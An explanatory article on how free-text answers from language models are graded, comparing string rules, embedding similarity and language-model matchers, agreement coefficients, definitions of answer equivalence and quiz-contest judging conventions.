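# Grading free-text answers from language models by meaning, and the risk of letting language models do the grading

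## Why free-text answers are hard to mark automatically

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, answer questions in ordinary prose, so measuring how often they are right means marking that prose. Suppose the question is "Who wrote Nineteen Eighty-Four?", the answer key is "George Orwell", and three models reply "Eric Arthur Blair", "the British author George Orwell" and "George Eliot". A person who knows that George Orwell was Blair's pen name marks only "George Eliot" wrong. A program that accepts only exact matches rejects all three, and a program that counts shared words gives "George Eliot" half marks and "Eric Arthur Blair" none.

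A *response* is the text that a model under test produces. A *reference answer* is an answer that the test's writers have accepted in advance as correct, and a *grader* is the person, string-comparing program or other language model that marks the response correct or incorrect. People are the most trusted graders but also the slowest. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) budgeted 75 hours of human work to mark and analyse nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare models, may hold several thousand.

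*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) states the grading problem in terms of sets. Let Q be the question, R the response, and A the set of all texts that answer Q correctly. The grader must decide whether R is in A. If A has exactly one member, comparing strings is enough. In mathematics A can be infinite (1/2, 0.5, 2/4 and so on), but a symbolic math program can often check whether two expressions are equal. Ordinary language has no equivalent check. The correct answers to the Orwell question can't all be listed, because they include two names, descriptions such as "the man who wrote Animal Farm", translations, and every sentence that adds polite wording to one of these.

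The formulation assumes, as Chandak and colleagues openly state, that every response is definitely right or wrong, so the set A of correct responses has a clear boundary. Someone has to decide whether "Blair" on its own is a correct answer, for example, before any grader can be right or wrong about it.

### Three ways to grade

Comparing strings takes almost no computation, less than any other method, and returns the same result every time. Exact match accepts a response only if its text equals a reference answer after light clean-up, such as deleting punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit, with a score from 0 to 1 based on the words that the response and the reference answer share. In effect, both replace the set A with the few strings that someone wrote down, plus others with similar spelling.

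A language model can grade free-text answers with or without a reference answer. A *matcher* receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. A *reference-free judge* receives only the question and the response, and must decide whether the response is correct. The two tasks are equivalent only when every correct answer is a rewording of the reference answer. For example, if the question is "Name a novel by George Orwell" and the reference answer is "Animal Farm", the response "Burmese Days" is correct but doesn't match the reference answer.

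Benchmark authors can also restrict the form of the answer. Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple choice in 1916 as a quick alternative to marking essays. It puts one correct answer among several wrong ones, which reduces A to a single member and lets any program do the marking. But the model then has to recognise the right answer rather than produce it. Given the options Orwell, Chaucer, Austen and Dickens, a model can pick Orwell just by guessing that the novel dates from the twentieth century. Limiting answers to a few words keeps the task closer to the original, but still allows several correct answers, such as "Orwell", "Eric Blair" and "George Orwell".

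When a language model does the grading, one model's score depends on another model's judgement, which is not a concern with string comparison. The two models may have learned the same error from similar training text, and a grader without an answer key would then mark that error correct. A grader may also favour responses from its own developer's models. An answer key reduces these risks because the grader doesn't need to know who wrote a book, for example, but it must still recognise that Eric Blair and George Orwell are the same person.

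Self-supervised learning is unrelated to this kind of supervision, despite the similar name. It is a training method that needs no grader, because the text itself supplies the training signal. For example, the training program hides the next word and adjusts the model according to how well it predicted that word.

### Lenient and strict errors

A grader makes a *lenient error* (a false positive) when it accepts an incorrect response such as "George Eliot". It makes a *strict error* (a false negative) when it rejects a correct one such as "Eric Arthur Blair". Identifying either error requires a verdict to compare against, which in practice comes from people who follow written rules. Thakur and colleagues told their human markers to reject "December" where the reference answer was "December 20", and to accept "December 20, in Paris" unless the extra detail was wrong. Accepting "December" would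 therefore be a lenient error under their rules, but not under a looser rule.

The two errors push a model's score in opposite directions:

reported accuracy = true accuracy + lenient errors − strict errors

with each error counted as a share of all responses. Suppose that 70 of 100 responses are correct, and that a grader accepts 6 wrong ones and rejects 6 right ones. It reports 70%, exactly the true figure, although 12 of its verdicts are wrong. A grader that makes only the 6 strict errors reports 64%. So an accurate total does not prove that the individual verdicts are sound, and a grader with fewer errors can produce a worse total.

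String comparison can distort the ranking of models because its errors may not affect them all equally. As Thakur and colleagues point out, models tuned for conversation tend to give longer answers, so a rule that requires an exact string penalises them more than terse models that know the same facts.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to check a grader is to have people mark a sample of the same responses and count how often the grader agrees with them. This measure, called percent agreement, is misleading when most responses are correct or most are incorrect. If 90% of a model's responses are correct, a grader that marks every response correct without reading it will agree with the human markers 90% of the time.

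An agreement coefficient subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to be expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; negative values are possible. The two common coefficients differ only in p_e. Let h be the share of responses that the human accepts and g the share that the grader accepts. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, takes the two rates as they are:

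p_e = h × g + (1 − h) × (1 − g)

Scott's pi, from 1955, first averages them into m = (h + g) / 2 and then sets:

p_e = m² + (1 − m)²

For the grader that accepts everything, h is 0.9 and g is 1. Kappa's chance term is then 0.9, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Pi's chance term is 0.905, so pi is about −0.05. The table compares this grader with two others that also agree with the human on 90 of 100 responses.

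| Grader's behaviour | Correct responses, of 100 | Percent agreement | Kappa | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 90% | 0 | −0.05 |
| Accepts 5 wrong responses, rejects 5 right ones | 90 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Accepts 5 wrong responses, rejects 5 right ones | 50 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The drop from 0.80 to 0.44 is fair, even though the grader makes ten mistakes in both cases, because it misses a larger share of the wrong answers. If it accepts 5 wrong answers, it misses half of them when 90 responses are correct and 10 are wrong, but only a tenth when 50 are wrong.

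Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an early version of their paper, then switched to pi because kappa calculates chance agreement from each marker's own acceptance rate. If a grader accepts more responses than the human does, that difference becomes part of kappa's baseline, even though it is part of what the comparison should detect. Pi instead measures how far the grader and the human are from being interchangeable. The two coefficients are identical when both markers accept the same share of responses, as in the lower two rows of the table, and the choice between them matters little for graders that agree closely with people.

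The gap between percent agreement and the coefficients matters in practice. In the same experiment, eleven language models and two string rules graded answers to questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Nearly all the graders reached high percent agreement with the human markers, yet some above 90% still gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, agreed with people on well over 80% of responses but had a pi of only 0.59. Where pi was above 0.80, scores stayed within about 5 points of the human figure, but 5 points can easily exceed the difference between two models that someone wants to compare. A coefficient also doesn't show the direction of the error, because it pools lenient and strict mistakes, so a careful report gives both counts as well.

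### From exact match to model graders

Exact match became a standard measure in reading comprehension, where a program reads a passage and answers questions about it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 questions on Wikipedia articles and required every answer to be a segment of the passage. For example, when asked what causes precipitation to fall, the program should return the word "gravity". They saw it as an important benefit that such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. They also gathered at least two further human answers for each question used in testing, so that exact match could accept more than one answer. Even so, people scored 86.8% on token F1 and only 77.0% on exact match. Some of the shortfall on exact match reflects ambiguity, which Rajpurkar and colleagues found in about 6% of a hand-checked sample. Much of the rest must come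 from people who marked a slightly longer or shorter stretch of the same sentence, since partial overlaps account for the 10 points between the two measures.

Errors caused by strict marking became harder to ignore once researchers applied exact match and token F1 to answers that did not have to come from a given passage. *Quasar* (2017), a set of question-answering datasets, used both measures on free-form answers and reports that human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the key had "zero". It describes the measures as far from perfect but says that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful.

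Language models became popular as graders in 2023, at first for comparing answers rather than marking them correct or incorrect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures are not corrected for chance. If each answer is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and the corrected coefficients are about 0.70 and 0.62. The figures also concern preferences, on which people legitimately differ, so they are weak evidence that a model can tell whether a factual answer is correct. Chandak and colleagues, who favour matchers, think matching would have looked much less convincing two years before their 2025 study.

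*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses a language model to grade responses to 1,000 questions from SQuAD, the dataset that made exact match familiar. The grader decides whether each response means the same as the reference answer.

### Benchmarks that use a model grader in 2026

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 expert-level questions, some multiple-choice and some short-answer, and describes them as suitable for automated grading. A matcher grades the short answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks new models, now uses HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades the responses. The same model grades AA-Omniscience v1.1, a test of 3,000 factual questions, where it labels each response as correct, incorrect,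 partial answer or not attempted.

Both tests count towards the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average that it uses to rank models. Five of the nine benchmarks in version 5.0.1 are graded at least partly by a model, and together they account for 60% of the weight. Besides the two short-answer tests, these are GDP.pdf, where GPT-5.6 Luna checks answers about long documents against a list of criteria; FrontierCode 2.0, which combines software tests with a model judge; and AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. AA-Briefcase uses panels of three models from different developers to reduce bias towards submissions from the same model family. HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience have a single grader, which marks OpenAI's models as well as those of other developers. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA need no model grader, because a program can inspect the finished work.

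In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older graders in its index with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.7 points. The same release updated another benchmark in the index, so the new grader does not account for all of the change. The company chose the grader for its strong agreement with human judgment, but its announcement included no figure for that agreement.

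Academic benchmarks differ in the task they give the grader. The prompt in *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of reasoning over very large document collections, tells the model to compare two answers without trying to solve the problem, so the model acts purely as a matcher. The grader in the medical suite *Medmarks* (2026) also has a reference answer, but its instructions describe that answer as correct and often incomplete, and tell the grader to flag claims that conflict with standard medical knowledge. To that extent the grader works as a reference-free judge, and its own medical knowledge affects the result. *RECON* (2026), which tests memory over long texts, has two models from different developers mark each free-form response and averages their verdicts, so a split decision earns half a point.

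Even short answers can still need a model grader. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tells models to answer in one to three words, but still uses a language model to compare their answers with the accepted ones. On its multiple-choice questions, models should return a single letter. A program looks for that letter in the response, and a language model takes over if the program cannot find it.

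## What it means for two answers to say the same thing

String rules decide from spelling alone whether a response and a reference answer say the same thing. Let K be the set of reference answers to a question and r the response. Exact match is then:

EM(r) = 1 if r is in K, and 0 otherwise

Even the usual clean-up can change an answer's meaning. H. G. Wells wrote *The Invisible Man* and Ralph Ellison wrote *Invisible Man*, and deleting "the" makes the two titles identical.

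Token F1 compares individual words (tokens) instead of whole texts. Suppose the response has |r| words, a reference answer k has |k| words, and the two share s words:

precision = s / |r|

recall = s / |k|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2s / (|r| + |k|)

Precision falls when the response contains extra words, and recall falls when it leaves out words from the reference answer. If K contains several reference answers, the program compares the response with each and keeps the highest score. The three responses from the opening example score as follows, with "George Orwell" as the only reference answer and articles deleted.

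| Response | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Arthur Blair | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the British author George Orwell | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| George Eliot | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding "Eric Arthur Blair" to the key K raises that response's score to 1 and would give "Eric Blair" 0.8. "George Eliot" still scores 0.5, because adding an answer to the key can't lower any score.

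Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) give similar examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. One question asks what is typical of Southern California's weather besides sunny days. The answer "rain" scores 0.67 against the key "infrequent rain", although it means nearly the opposite. "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim about computational complexity. "Napoleon" scores 0 against "Napoleon's".

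Bulian and colleagues found little support for reading a score between 0 and 1 as a degree of correctness. Among answers that shared at least one word with the key, the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers was similar whatever the score.

Using token F1 to accept or reject an answer also requires choosing a threshold. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) give the example of the reference answer "World Health Organization global public health leader" and the response "WHO global leader". The reference has 7 words, the response has 3, and they share 2, so F1 is 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 accepts the response and a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. They also marked 1,688 answers to a reading-comprehension test by hand. Token F1 gave a different verdict from theirs on 303 answers at a threshold of 0.3, 51 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.7. Exact match wrongly rejected 102 of the same answers,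 so token F1 was clearly better than exact match at 0.5 and clearly worse at 0.3.

### Containment and embedding similarity

A containment rule avoids penalising long answers by accepting any response that contains a reference answer. If the reference answer is "George Orwell", the rule accepts "the British author George Orwell" but still rejects "Eric Arthur Blair". It also accepts "It was not George Orwell but Aldous Huxley", because it ignores the words around the match. If the program compares characters rather than whole words, the reference answer "no" matches "I do not know".

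Such lenient errors seem rare in practice. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, applied a containment rule to 7,500 responses from language models and found only 11 such errors. Models presumably rarely mention the right answer without endorsing it. Strict errors were far more common because the rule can't match, for example, "atomic bomb" with "nuclear weapon". Cohen's kappa between the rule and the human majority ranged from 0.28 to 0.61, depending on the model and the question set.

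Researchers still use these rules. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, count a SQuAD answer as correct if it contains a reference answer or reaches a token F1 of at least 0.8. They then train a small classifier to predict those verdicts, so the classifier learns any errors in the rule. With a single reference answer, their rule would accept "P is not equal to NP" in the example above. SQuAD's additional reference answers make the rule reject fewer correct answers, but they don't stop it from accepting wrong ones.

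Embedding similarity tries to get past spelling. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word or text, and words that occur in similar contexts receive similar lists. A program can compare two embeddings u and v by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction. BERTScore, a widely used version, pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. It can score "atomic bomb" and "nuclear weapon" as close. But words with opposite or competing meanings also occur in similar contexts, so they can score as close too. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports that embedding methods wrongly treated "king" and "queen", "left" and "right", and "apple" and "pear" as equivalent. A right answer and a plausible wrong one often form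 such a pair, because they usually belong to the same category.

Badshah and Sajjad accepted an answer when its BERTScore was at least 0.5. In 12 of their 16 combinations of model and question set, BERTScore matched people's judgments less well than the containment rule did, mainly because it accepted too many wrong answers.

Training on human verdicts helps, but the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of question. Bulian and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict whether people would call two answers equivalent. Their model, BERT matching (BEM), agreed with human raters on about 90% of SQuAD pairs. On the 1,688 answers in *CFMatch*, BEM disagreed with the human verdict 702 times, often by accepting pairs such as "more" and "less" or "Wednesday" and "Thursday".

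### Two definitions of equivalence

None of these scores defines what it is supposed to measure. Bulian and colleagues define answer equivalence by asking whether the response could replace the reference answer without loss. Two conditions must hold, given the question and the passage that contains the answer:

1. The response contains at least as much relevant information as the reference answer, and omits nothing relevant.
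2. The response adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous detail.

They turned these conditions into a series of questions for human raters, who saw the question, the passage and both answers. A rater first decided whether the response was a completely different answer. If it was, the pair counted as not equivalent and the rating ended. Otherwise, the rater decided whether the response would give the person asking at least as much important information as the reference answer, without adding anything misleading or superfluous. If so, the pair counted as equivalent. If not, the rater recorded whether the response had removed important information, added misleading or excessive information, or both.

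Bulian and colleagues needed several attempts to word the rating instructions. An earlier version simply asked whether one answer could replace the other, and raters were often confused about the details. The final version never uses the word "equivalent", because the researchers expected people to interpret it in different ways. With these instructions, two randomly chosen raters agreed on 92% of the pairs that more than one person had rated. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.84.

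Raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. The collection left out every response that exactly matched a reference answer, so exact match would have rejected all the pairs, more than half of them wrongly. That share depends on which program wrote the answers, so it isn't a general error rate for exact match.

Whether two answers count as equivalent depends on which one is the key. One SQuAD question asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the key is only "location". A response that describes the city's location on the border of several large floral regions improves on the key and passes. If the longer text were the key, "location" would leave out relevant information and fail. Any score that is the same in both directions, such as token F1, must get one of these cases wrong. When Bulian and colleagues tested a version of BEM that ignored the order of the two answers, accuracy on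 their test set fell from 89.7% to 84.6%.

Whether two answers mean the same thing can also depend on the question. "Secondary school" can stand in for "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring, but not if it asks about schools. BEM's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.7% when its input included the question as well as the answers. Adding the passage lowered it to 89.5%, perhaps because the passage matters for only 2–3% of the pairs and is otherwise a distraction.

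The other definition comes from logic. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Under two-way entailment, two answers mean the same if each entails the other, given the question. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use this test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which estimates how uncertain a model is about an answer. The method has four steps:

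1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output.
2. Check pairs of answers for entailment in both directions.
3. Put answers that entail each other in the same group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C), where p(C) is the probability of group C.

Low entropy means the model keeps giving the same answer, and high entropy means its answers vary in meaning. Suppose eight of ten sampled answers are Orwell, in four wordings that each occur twice, and the other two are Huxley, in identical wording. Grouping the answers by meaning gives one group of eight and one of two. If each group's share of the samples is its probability, the entropy is 0.50. A program that groups identical strings instead finds five groups of two and an entropy of 1.61, which makes the model look far less certain than it is.

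A two-way test suits this purpose because neither answer in a pair is the standard for the other, and a one-way test would not divide the samples into clear groups. A grader, however, has an answer key, so it can reasonably accept a response that is more informative than the key.

### How the definitions handle hard cases

The table applies both definitions literally. The names answer the question about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the places answer "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and 8,849 m is the height of Mount Everest. The range in centimetres comes from a SQuAD question about rising sea levels. The two dates come from Badshah and Sajjad's experiment, in a question about when two American football teams, the New England Patriots and the Miami Dolphins, last played each other.

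| Case | Reference answer | Response | One-directional equivalence | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | George Orwell | Eric Arthur Blair | Yes | Yes |
| More detail | France | Paris | Yes | No |
| Less detail | Paris | France | No | No |
| Different units | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | Yes | Yes |
| Rounding | 8,849 m | about 8,850 m | Unclear | No |
| True addition | George Orwell | George Orwell, who also wrote Animal Farm | Yes | No |
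| False addition | George Orwell | George Orwell, the American novelist | No | No |
| Hedge | George Orwell | probably George Orwell | Unclear | No |
| Two answers | George Orwell | George Orwell or Aldous Huxley | No | No |
| Another date | November 24, 2024 | January 1, 2023 | No | No |

Two-way entailment, which requires each answer to entail the other, is often too strict for grading. If the reference answer is "France", the more informative response "Paris" fails, because "Paris" entails "France" but "France" does not entail "Paris". If the reference answer is "George Orwell", a response that adds a detail about him fails whether the detail is true or false, because the name alone does not entail it.

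The one-directional definition separates true additions from false ones only if the grader knows which are true. The answer key doesn't include Orwell's nationality, so the grader can't check it there. Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepted responses with more specific details, such as a middle name or an exact date, even though a language model may have invented them.

A grader that knows more or calculates better will make fewer mistakes in some of these cases, such as recognising that Blair and Orwell are the same person, converting centimetres to metres, or detecting a false addition. However, the people who run the test have to decide in advance how much detail a question requires, how far off a number may be, and whether a model should lose its mark for saying "probably", because no amount of knowledge can settle these questions.

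### Conventions from quiz contests

Quiz organisers have had to write such decisions down because contestants complain when similar answers receive different rulings. National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), which supplies questions and rules for American school and college quizzes, publishes detailed rules for judging answers. Other organisers reuse them; for example, International Academic Competitions' *Official Conventions, Precedents, and Standards for Answer Acceptance* (2024) reproduces some sections word for word.

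In *PEDANTS*, Li and colleagues adapted rules from NAQT, the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and an earlier question-answering competition for computers. They examined 200 answer pairs on which BEM and human raters disagreed, looked for contest rules that explained the disagreements, and removed rules that only make sense for speech, such as how to treat a contestant who pronounces "koan" as "cone". Seven rules remained:

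1. Accept widely recognised aliases.
2. Require exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation.
3. Accept less detail if the response keeps the essential information.
4. Accept more detail if it doesn't contradict the question or the key.
5. Judge meaning, not the number of shared words.
6. Reject irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions.
7. Accept a correct response even if it is missing from the key.

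**Aliases.** An answer can name the right person or country and still be rejected. NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* (2025) accept pseudonyms and birth names, so "Eric Blair" would pass for George Orwell. They accept nicknames only if nearly everyone knows them, which admits "LBJ" for Lyndon B. Johnson but not "Landslide Lyndon". "Siam" is acceptable for Thailand in questions about the period when that name was used, but not in a question about Thai politics in the 21st century. The rules therefore also test whether the contestant uses a name that fits the question.

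Graders also need a rule for spelling errors. In typed answers, NAQT ignores them unless they suggest a different answer. If the answer is the Edmonton Oilers, NAQT accepts "Edmonton Oiglerfsd" but rejects "Edmonton Fla", because the player seems to have started typing "Flames".

The wording of the question often determines how much detail an answer needs. In *CFMatch*, "1945" is a correct answer to "What year did World War II end?" even though the answer key gives the full date. In *PEDANTS*, "2021" is not enough for "When did Joe Biden become the president of the US?", where the key is January 20, 2021. The required precision also depends on the key. For a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, "Europe" is wrong when the key is "France" and right when the key is "Europe".

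Similar cases can still receive different verdicts. In one example in *PEDANTS*, a boulder flattens a man's hand, and Li and colleagues reject "a rock" because a rock can be any size. In another, from *Jeopardy!*, the reference answer is "laparoscope", and they accept "endoscope", a broader term for instruments that look inside the body. Both responses replace a specific word with a more general one, and both fit their question. The rule that an answer must keep the essential information does not explain the difference, because it does not specify which information is essential.

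NAQT reduces this problem by underlining the required part of each answer in the key, so the question writer decides in advance what a player must say. Its moderators can also ask a player to be more specific. If the answer is William Henry Harrison, a player who says "Harrison" will probably get a second chance, since two American presidents had that surname. A benchmark that asks each question only once can't do this, so it needs a rule for whether "Harrison" counts as right or wrong.

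**Numbers and units.** Li and colleagues reject "18 feet" as the height a giraffe can reach because the answer key gives a range, 16–20 feet. NAQT doesn't accept 3.14 for pi, and in calculation questions it accepts 3/5 but not 6/10, although they are equal. The rule about fractions makes sense when simplifying is part of the task, but it would be wrong as a general test of whether two answers mean the same thing.

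Organisers also disagree about missing units. NAQT assumes that a bare number is in the units that the question specifies. The *Judging Guidelines* for a question-answering competition at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, require the response to state the units. A response of "50" could therefore pass under NAQT's rules and fail under TREC's, even if both organisers agree on the facts.

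Allowing for rounding creates another problem for methods that group answers. Suppose two numbers count as equivalent if they differ by at most 1%. Then 100 matches 100.9, and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 does not match 101.8. The groups now depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. A grader with an answer key avoids this by comparing every response with the same number.

A grader may not apply a rule even when it is written down. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, their rules and some examples, and had it write and mark further examples. It disagreed with people most often about exact numbers, for instance by treating "2010" as equivalent to "2008–2010". Even after GPT-4 had checked its own verdicts, Li and colleagues changed 180 of the 300 they reviewed, most of which concerned numbers.

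A correct answer can come with a false addition. One *Jeopardy!* clue quoted Martin Luther King's words about having seen the promised land. A contestant named King but attributed the words to the wrong speech, "I Have a Dream." The show at first ruled the response correct, then later reversed the decision. A more lenient rule would accept the name and ignore the speech, because the clue asked only for a person.

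Which rule is better depends on what the test should measure. Errors about other matters are irrelevant if the test is meant to show whether a model knows who said something, but they matter if the score should show how far users can trust a whole response. The strict rule is harder on models that write long answers, because each extra claim is another chance for error. It also requires the grader to check facts that the answer key doesn't contain.

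A hedge changes how strongly a response commits to its answer but leaves the answer itself the same. "Probably George Orwell" does not entail that Orwell wrote the book, so it fails two-way entailment. Whether it passes the one-directional test depends on whether certainty counts as relevant information. If a grader ignores hedges, a model can add "probably" to every response without losing points, but if the grader rejects them, a model that hedges when it is uncertain scores worse than one that states its guesses confidently. A separate label for unattempted questions helps with "I don't know", but someone still has to decide how to label "I'm not sure, perhaps Orwell".

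**Two answers at once.** The TREC guidelines give no credit for a list of possible answers. Without such a rule, a model could improve its score by naming every plausible author. A containment rule would accept "George Orwell or Aldous Huxley", and token F1 would give it 0.57. But an answer containing "or" isn't always a guess. Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" as a cause of acquired immunodeficiency, although the key listed only HIV/AIDS. Both parts are correct, so a rule against lists should cover only competing answers.

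**Changing facts.** Some answers are correct only at a particular time. In Badshah and Sajjad's example, the answer key gives November 24, 2024 as the date of the last game between the Patriots and the Dolphins, and a model answered January 1, 2023. The model's answer may have been true when its training data ended. The key is now out of date too, since the two teams meet every season. The meaning of a relative date also depends on when it is given. Bulian and colleagues note that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to a question about the last Olympics only in June 2022.

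The TREC guidelines use the source document as the frame of reference, so the correct president of the United States is the one in office according to that document. A benchmark without source documents can instead state a date in each question. Otherwise a model may lose marks for a correct answer that is more recent than the reference answer.

Limiting answers to one or two words prevents most additions and hedges, but it doesn't settle which aliases count or how precise an answer must be.

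### Correct responses that match no listed answer

An answer can be correct without being equivalent to the key, because correctness depends on the facts, while equivalence depends on whether the two answers mean the same thing. The earlier response "Burmese Days", for example, was correct but did not match the key, "Animal Farm". *CFMatch* gives a similar example, in which the question is "When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA championship?" and the key contains the years 2015 and 2017. The team also won in 2022, so "2022" is correct, but it doesn't mean the same as either year in the key.

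Let A again be the set of all correct responses, and let E(K) be the set of responses equivalent to at least one reference answer. Responses in A but outside E(K), like "2022", are correct but unlisted. If the key contains a mistake or is out of date, E(K) also includes responses outside A, and a perfect matcher accepts those incorrect responses. Improving the matcher fixes neither problem, and gaps in the key can noticeably lower a model's measured score.

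NAQT's answer keys make a related distinction between alternatives that are fully equivalent to the main answer and those that are acceptable only because of how a particular question is worded. The keys put "or" before the first kind and "accept" before the second, so the key for a question about the Soviet Union might say "accept Russia". A benchmark that stores all its reference answers in one list loses this information, although a matcher may not need it, since it only has to compare the response with the list.

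Some correct alternatives are hard to foresee. A *Jeopardy!* clue asked which capital the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written about in a 19th-century encyclopedia entry. The expected answer was Moscow, but the judges eventually accepted a contestant's answer of Saint Petersburg. According to Li and colleagues, they did so because Russia's capital moved from Saint Petersburg to Moscow during Kropotkin's lifetime. Neither definition of equivalence could lead to that decision, because the two cities are clearly different answers.

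Contests deal with such cases through appeals. NAQT's *Official Rules* let players protest that a response should have been accepted or that a question had no correct answer. The organisers of EfficientQA, a 2020 competition for computer programs, similarly had people review the answers and give credit for correct ones missing from the key.

The seventh rule in *PEDANTS* requires an automatic grader to accept correct responses that the key omits, without an appeal. To apply it, the grader needs facts such as when the Warriors won or which city was Russia's capital in a given year. For those responses, it can't rely on the reference answer and works as a reference-free judge.

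## Grading with a language model that has the answer key

Language models that grade with an answer key (matchers) agree closely with people when a question has one correct answer and the key states it. When the key is incomplete, they reject many correct responses.

### What the matcher receives and returns

A matcher's prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the response and instructions for comparing the two answers. The instructions also specify a verdict format that a program can read. In the simplest format, the matcher prints a single digit. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) used this format for French medical questions, with 1 for equivalent answers and 0 for all others.

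A model that reasons at length may mention several answers before it settles on one, and a matcher could mistake an abandoned answer for the final one. Chandak and colleagues told such models to put their final answer between two tags, and passed only that part to the matcher. They also ran the matcher at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so that repeated runs vary less.

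A matcher can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Writing out the reasoning used more computation but did not make the verdicts more accurate. Accuracy also improved little beyond about 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

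Written reasons can still help people find grading mistakes that the score alone would not reveal, because the reasons and the score sometimes conflict. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark programming exams and return both a score and a rationale. They read the rationales from two runs in which a harsh instruction had produced many zeros. The rationale listed work deserving partial credit for 20% of the zeros in one run and 43% in the other.

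Some matchers use more than two labels, such as "partial answer" and "not attempted" in AA-Omniscience. These extra labels may be less reliable than a plain yes or no. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ran four graders twice on up to 427 answers. The verdict "cannot judge" and in-between verdicts such as "partial" changed most often between runs, while decisions between correct and incorrect were far more stable. Between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so leaving them out of a score discards mostly correct answers.

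### How one grading form handles hedges and extra claims

The previous section listed decisions that a benchmark's authors must make in advance, such as whether "probably George Orwell" counts as correct. A prompt that asks only whether two answers are equivalent leaves these decisions to the matcher. Feng and colleagues instead built a form, FactForm, in which the grader picks from fixed options and a program turns the choices into a score between 0 and 1. The main steps are:

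1. **Commitment.** A response with no real answer scores 0, and one that names several candidates scores 0.25.
2. **Relation to the key.** A response that is equivalent to a reference answer, or more specific and consistent with it, scores 1.
3. **Other evidence.** If the response does not match the key, the grader consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the score depends on how the response differs from the key and, for a completely different answer, on the grader's own knowledge.
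4. **Material error.** A false statement about the very thing that the question asks multiplies the score by 0.25, even if the response matches the key.

Call the result B. The grader also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the response, and the final score s is:

s = 0.9 × B + 0.1 × h

The table applies the form to the question about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with "George Orwell" as the reference answer.

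| Response | Path through the form | B |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Arthur Blair | One answer, equivalent to the key | 1 |
| probably George Orwell | One answer, equivalent to the key | 1 |
| George Orwell, the American novelist | Equivalent; the false detail is not about authorship | 1 |
| George Orwell, who wrote it with Aldous Huxley | Equivalent, but with a false claim about authorship | 0.25 |
| George Orwell or Aldous Huxley | Several candidates | 0.25 |
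| I don't know | No answer | 0 |

The hedged answer passes because it names one author and the scoring rules don't deduct for doubt. The answer with the false nationality also passes, although it would fail under Bulian and colleagues' definition of answer equivalence, which rules out misleading additions. To get a yes-or-no verdict, a benchmark can accept scores above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, "George Orwell or Aldous Huxley" always fails, because its score can't exceed 0.325 even if h is 1.

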